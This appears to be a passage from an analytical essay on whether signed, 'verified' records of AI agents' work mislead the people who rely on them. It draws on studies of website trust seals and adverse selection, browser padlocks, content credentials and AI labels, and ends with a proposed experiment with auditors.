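The researchers had set the count by hand so that it was always right. On 200 AI answers, 41 of them false, their working software's score separated true from false barely better than chance (0.535, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when the panel gives a false summary a high count. People who rely this heavily on a correct panel would probably also believe an incorrect one. An agent's record could easily cause that error. "Verified" in such a record usually means that nobody has changed the entries, but readers of the panel took the word to mean that the claims were true.

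### Why weak companies may want the mark most

Even if every reader understood a mark, the companies displaying it might be worse than average, a problem economists call adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. If a dubious shop can get the seal just as easily, it has more reason to apply.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this effect in about half a million popular websites. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, had given its seal to 924 of them. Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up for emails, installed downloads on test computers and looked for spam and spyware. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4 percent) untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others.

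A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman's counts show the reverse:

```
trustworthy sites with the seal:     874 / 516,183 = 0.17%
untrustworthy sites with the seal:    50 /  13,198 = 0.38%
```

A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The link between certification and untrustworthiness remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The certified group also seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of the 28 sites certified by January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006.

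TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. That shows TRUSTe did some screening, but not that the sites it certified were better than average. A fairer objection is that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict adware or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Part of the 5.4 percent therefore reflects a seal that covered less than visitors assumed. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. The data do not show why any site applied.

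Signed agent records are more prone to adverse selection than TRUSTe's seal was, because nobody screens the vendors who use them. Adding a hash chain and a signature costs a vendor about the same whether its agent is careful or reckless. If buyers start to prefer agents with "verified records", vendors of reckless agents will add them too.

### Treating a missing record as guilt

In the padlock survey, 74 percent of people who saw the padlock said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50 percent when the same shop had no padlock. Of those who mentioned that the padlock was missing, 17 percent said they would probably continue.

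In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, problems with credentials also reduced trust in genuine photographs. One genuine news post carried credentials marked "incomplete", which can happen when someone edits a picture in software that doesn't support the standard. Trust in the post fell by 0.48 points more than it did among people who saw it with ordinary credentials. Trust in another genuine news post, marked "invalid", fell by an extra 1.13 points. "Invalid" means that someone tampered with the credentials, so some suspicion was reasonable, but people also became less willing to believe a true claim.

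People seem to take a missing mark to mean the opposite of whatever the mark means. Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, studied labels on AI-generated images. LeeYouk reports that the labels made people more ready to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made pictures, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled ones.

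A gap in an agent's record could come from a small supplier's old software, a deleted customer email or a lost log. An opponent could also create one. Feng and colleagues warn that people could deliberately damage credentials to discredit honest media, and a company could similarly pass on a supplier's record with entries removed. But suspicion is sometimes justified, as when a company has lost approval records it had promised an insurer it would keep.

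### Auditors and procurement staff

None of these studies showed an agent's record to the people who would rely on it professionally. Tools for reading such records have mostly been published with demonstrations rather than studies of this kind. *AgentTrails* (2026), for example, offers usage scenarios as support for its method of reconstructing agents' work. Krombholz, Busse and colleagues, in *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn’t Need 2FA*, studied administrators as well as ordinary users, but they examined how people understand encryption, not how they decide whether to trust a company.

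Auditors should be less likely than shoppers to confuse an authentic record with a true one, because they are trained to recognise that a genuine invoice can contain a false amount. They also have time to ask for the bank's records. Training may not be enough when the format is new, and AI models acting as examiners in the Hearsay study greatly overrated how much of their evidence had independent support. An auditor who knows what a valid content credential is supposed to mean could also still be wrong about what it guarantees. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the specifications for these credentials fail to meet their own security goals, and advise against relying on them for financial disclosures or legal evidence.

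Adverse selection probably affects procurement teams more than any other readers. It can occur if buyers reward vendors for having verified records, even when everyone understands what the records prove. A buyer comparing thirty vendors may ask in a questionnaire whether each has signed agent records, knowing that a yes proves little. Vendors with poor agents will make sure they can answer yes, and a good vendor without such records would be penalised.

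### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report verified and attested checks separately | None with readers; Clifford's checking program already does it | Unknown |
| Show open questions first | Detailed disclosures of AI use in news, cited by LeeYouk | Readers checked sources more but trusted the news less |
| Replace the badge with a neutral icon | Padlock survey | Intention to order fell from 74 to 53 percent |
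| Name who wrote each part | Comments from participants in Feng and colleagues' study | Names of news organisations helped some people; others took "Adobe" to mean manipulation |
| Warn readers that the system can be wrong | An experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues | General trust fell, but reliance on particular misleading articles did not |

The last row suggests that a disclaimer may not work, because people can accept a general warning and still believe the item in front of them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) includes a design for a related test, in which half the participants learn that a platform's AI labels are sometimes wrong before they judge four posts. Changing the wording or the icon may not help much either. Feng and colleagues tried 18 versions of their indicator and detected no difference in trust, accuracy or understanding. Participants rated their own understanding at 4.1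 out of 5 on average, though some treated a fault in the credentials as a fault in the picture.

Separating verified from attested checks looks more promising than a general warning, since it shows which entry each limit applies to. The invoice record could show "entries unchanged: confirmed" and, directly below, "bank account belongs to supplier: no evidence". This format resembles the panel of claims that worked well in Zhang and colleagues' study, although that panel had correct answers to display.

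A vendor that shows its open questions first may lose business to one that hides the same gaps. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults judged text to be less accurate when it carried an AI label. A vendor that drops a badge on its own may also lose business to competitors that keep theirs. Google was able to remove the padlock from every website in Chrome at once, so no shop lost out to its competitors. A marketplace for agents or a large buyer could likewise require every vendor to use the same layout.

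### The case for a plain verdict

As certifiers and safety engineers argue, some readers would be better served by a short conclusion from a body that is accountable for it, such as "an auditor tested this agent's payment controls in March and found them effective". Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this, because a simple display helped people a great deal when it was correct.

Edelman's study includes a stricter mark, the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine privacy seal. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and undergo a detailed examination. SiteAdvisor rated 3 of the 287 sites with the seal untrustworthy, or 1 percent, compared with an average of 2.5 percent. With so few sites, the difference could be due to chance. The seal closed to new applicants after few companies had joined, so careful examination may produce a better mark that too few companies want.

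Neither certifier was very accountable for its seal. TRUSTe's terms forbade visitors from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine's disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they carelessly approve a bad site. A plain verdict would probably mislead a bookkeeper less than a technical record would, provided the certifier was liable in this way and the verdict's scope was clearly stated. Otherwise the verdict is another badge, and it is more persuasive because it appears to come from an expert.

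### An experiment with the people who rely on records

A trial could settle much of this question by showing auditors, insurers and procurement staff the same agent record, with and without its limits stated. Each participant would decide whether to approve an €18,000 payment or ask for more evidence. One group would see the record under the heading "verified", with the limits in a linked document. Another would see the unsupported and disputed entries first, with the writer of each entry named. A third would see only a named auditor's verdict.

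Every signature should be valid, but only half the payments should be sound, with a bank account that matches the supplier register. The other half should have no evidence for the account. Without the sound payments, a display that made people suspicious of everything would look like a success. Some sound records should lack an unimportant entry, to measure how harshly people treat a harmless gap. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) proposes a similar test for media, in which the final stage introduces a missing or conflicting record and researchers judge the decision people reach.

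A trial with about 150 people in each group, each judging one unsupported payment, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in approvals from 40 percent when people saw "verified" to 25 percent when the limits were stated, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If stating the limits reduced approvals of unsupported payments but not of supported ones, that would support Toraman's and Clifford's approach. If it reduced both equally, readers would be treating honest caveats as a warning about the vendor. If it changed nothing, designers would have little reason to keep stating the limits for these readers and a strong reason to remove the word "verified".
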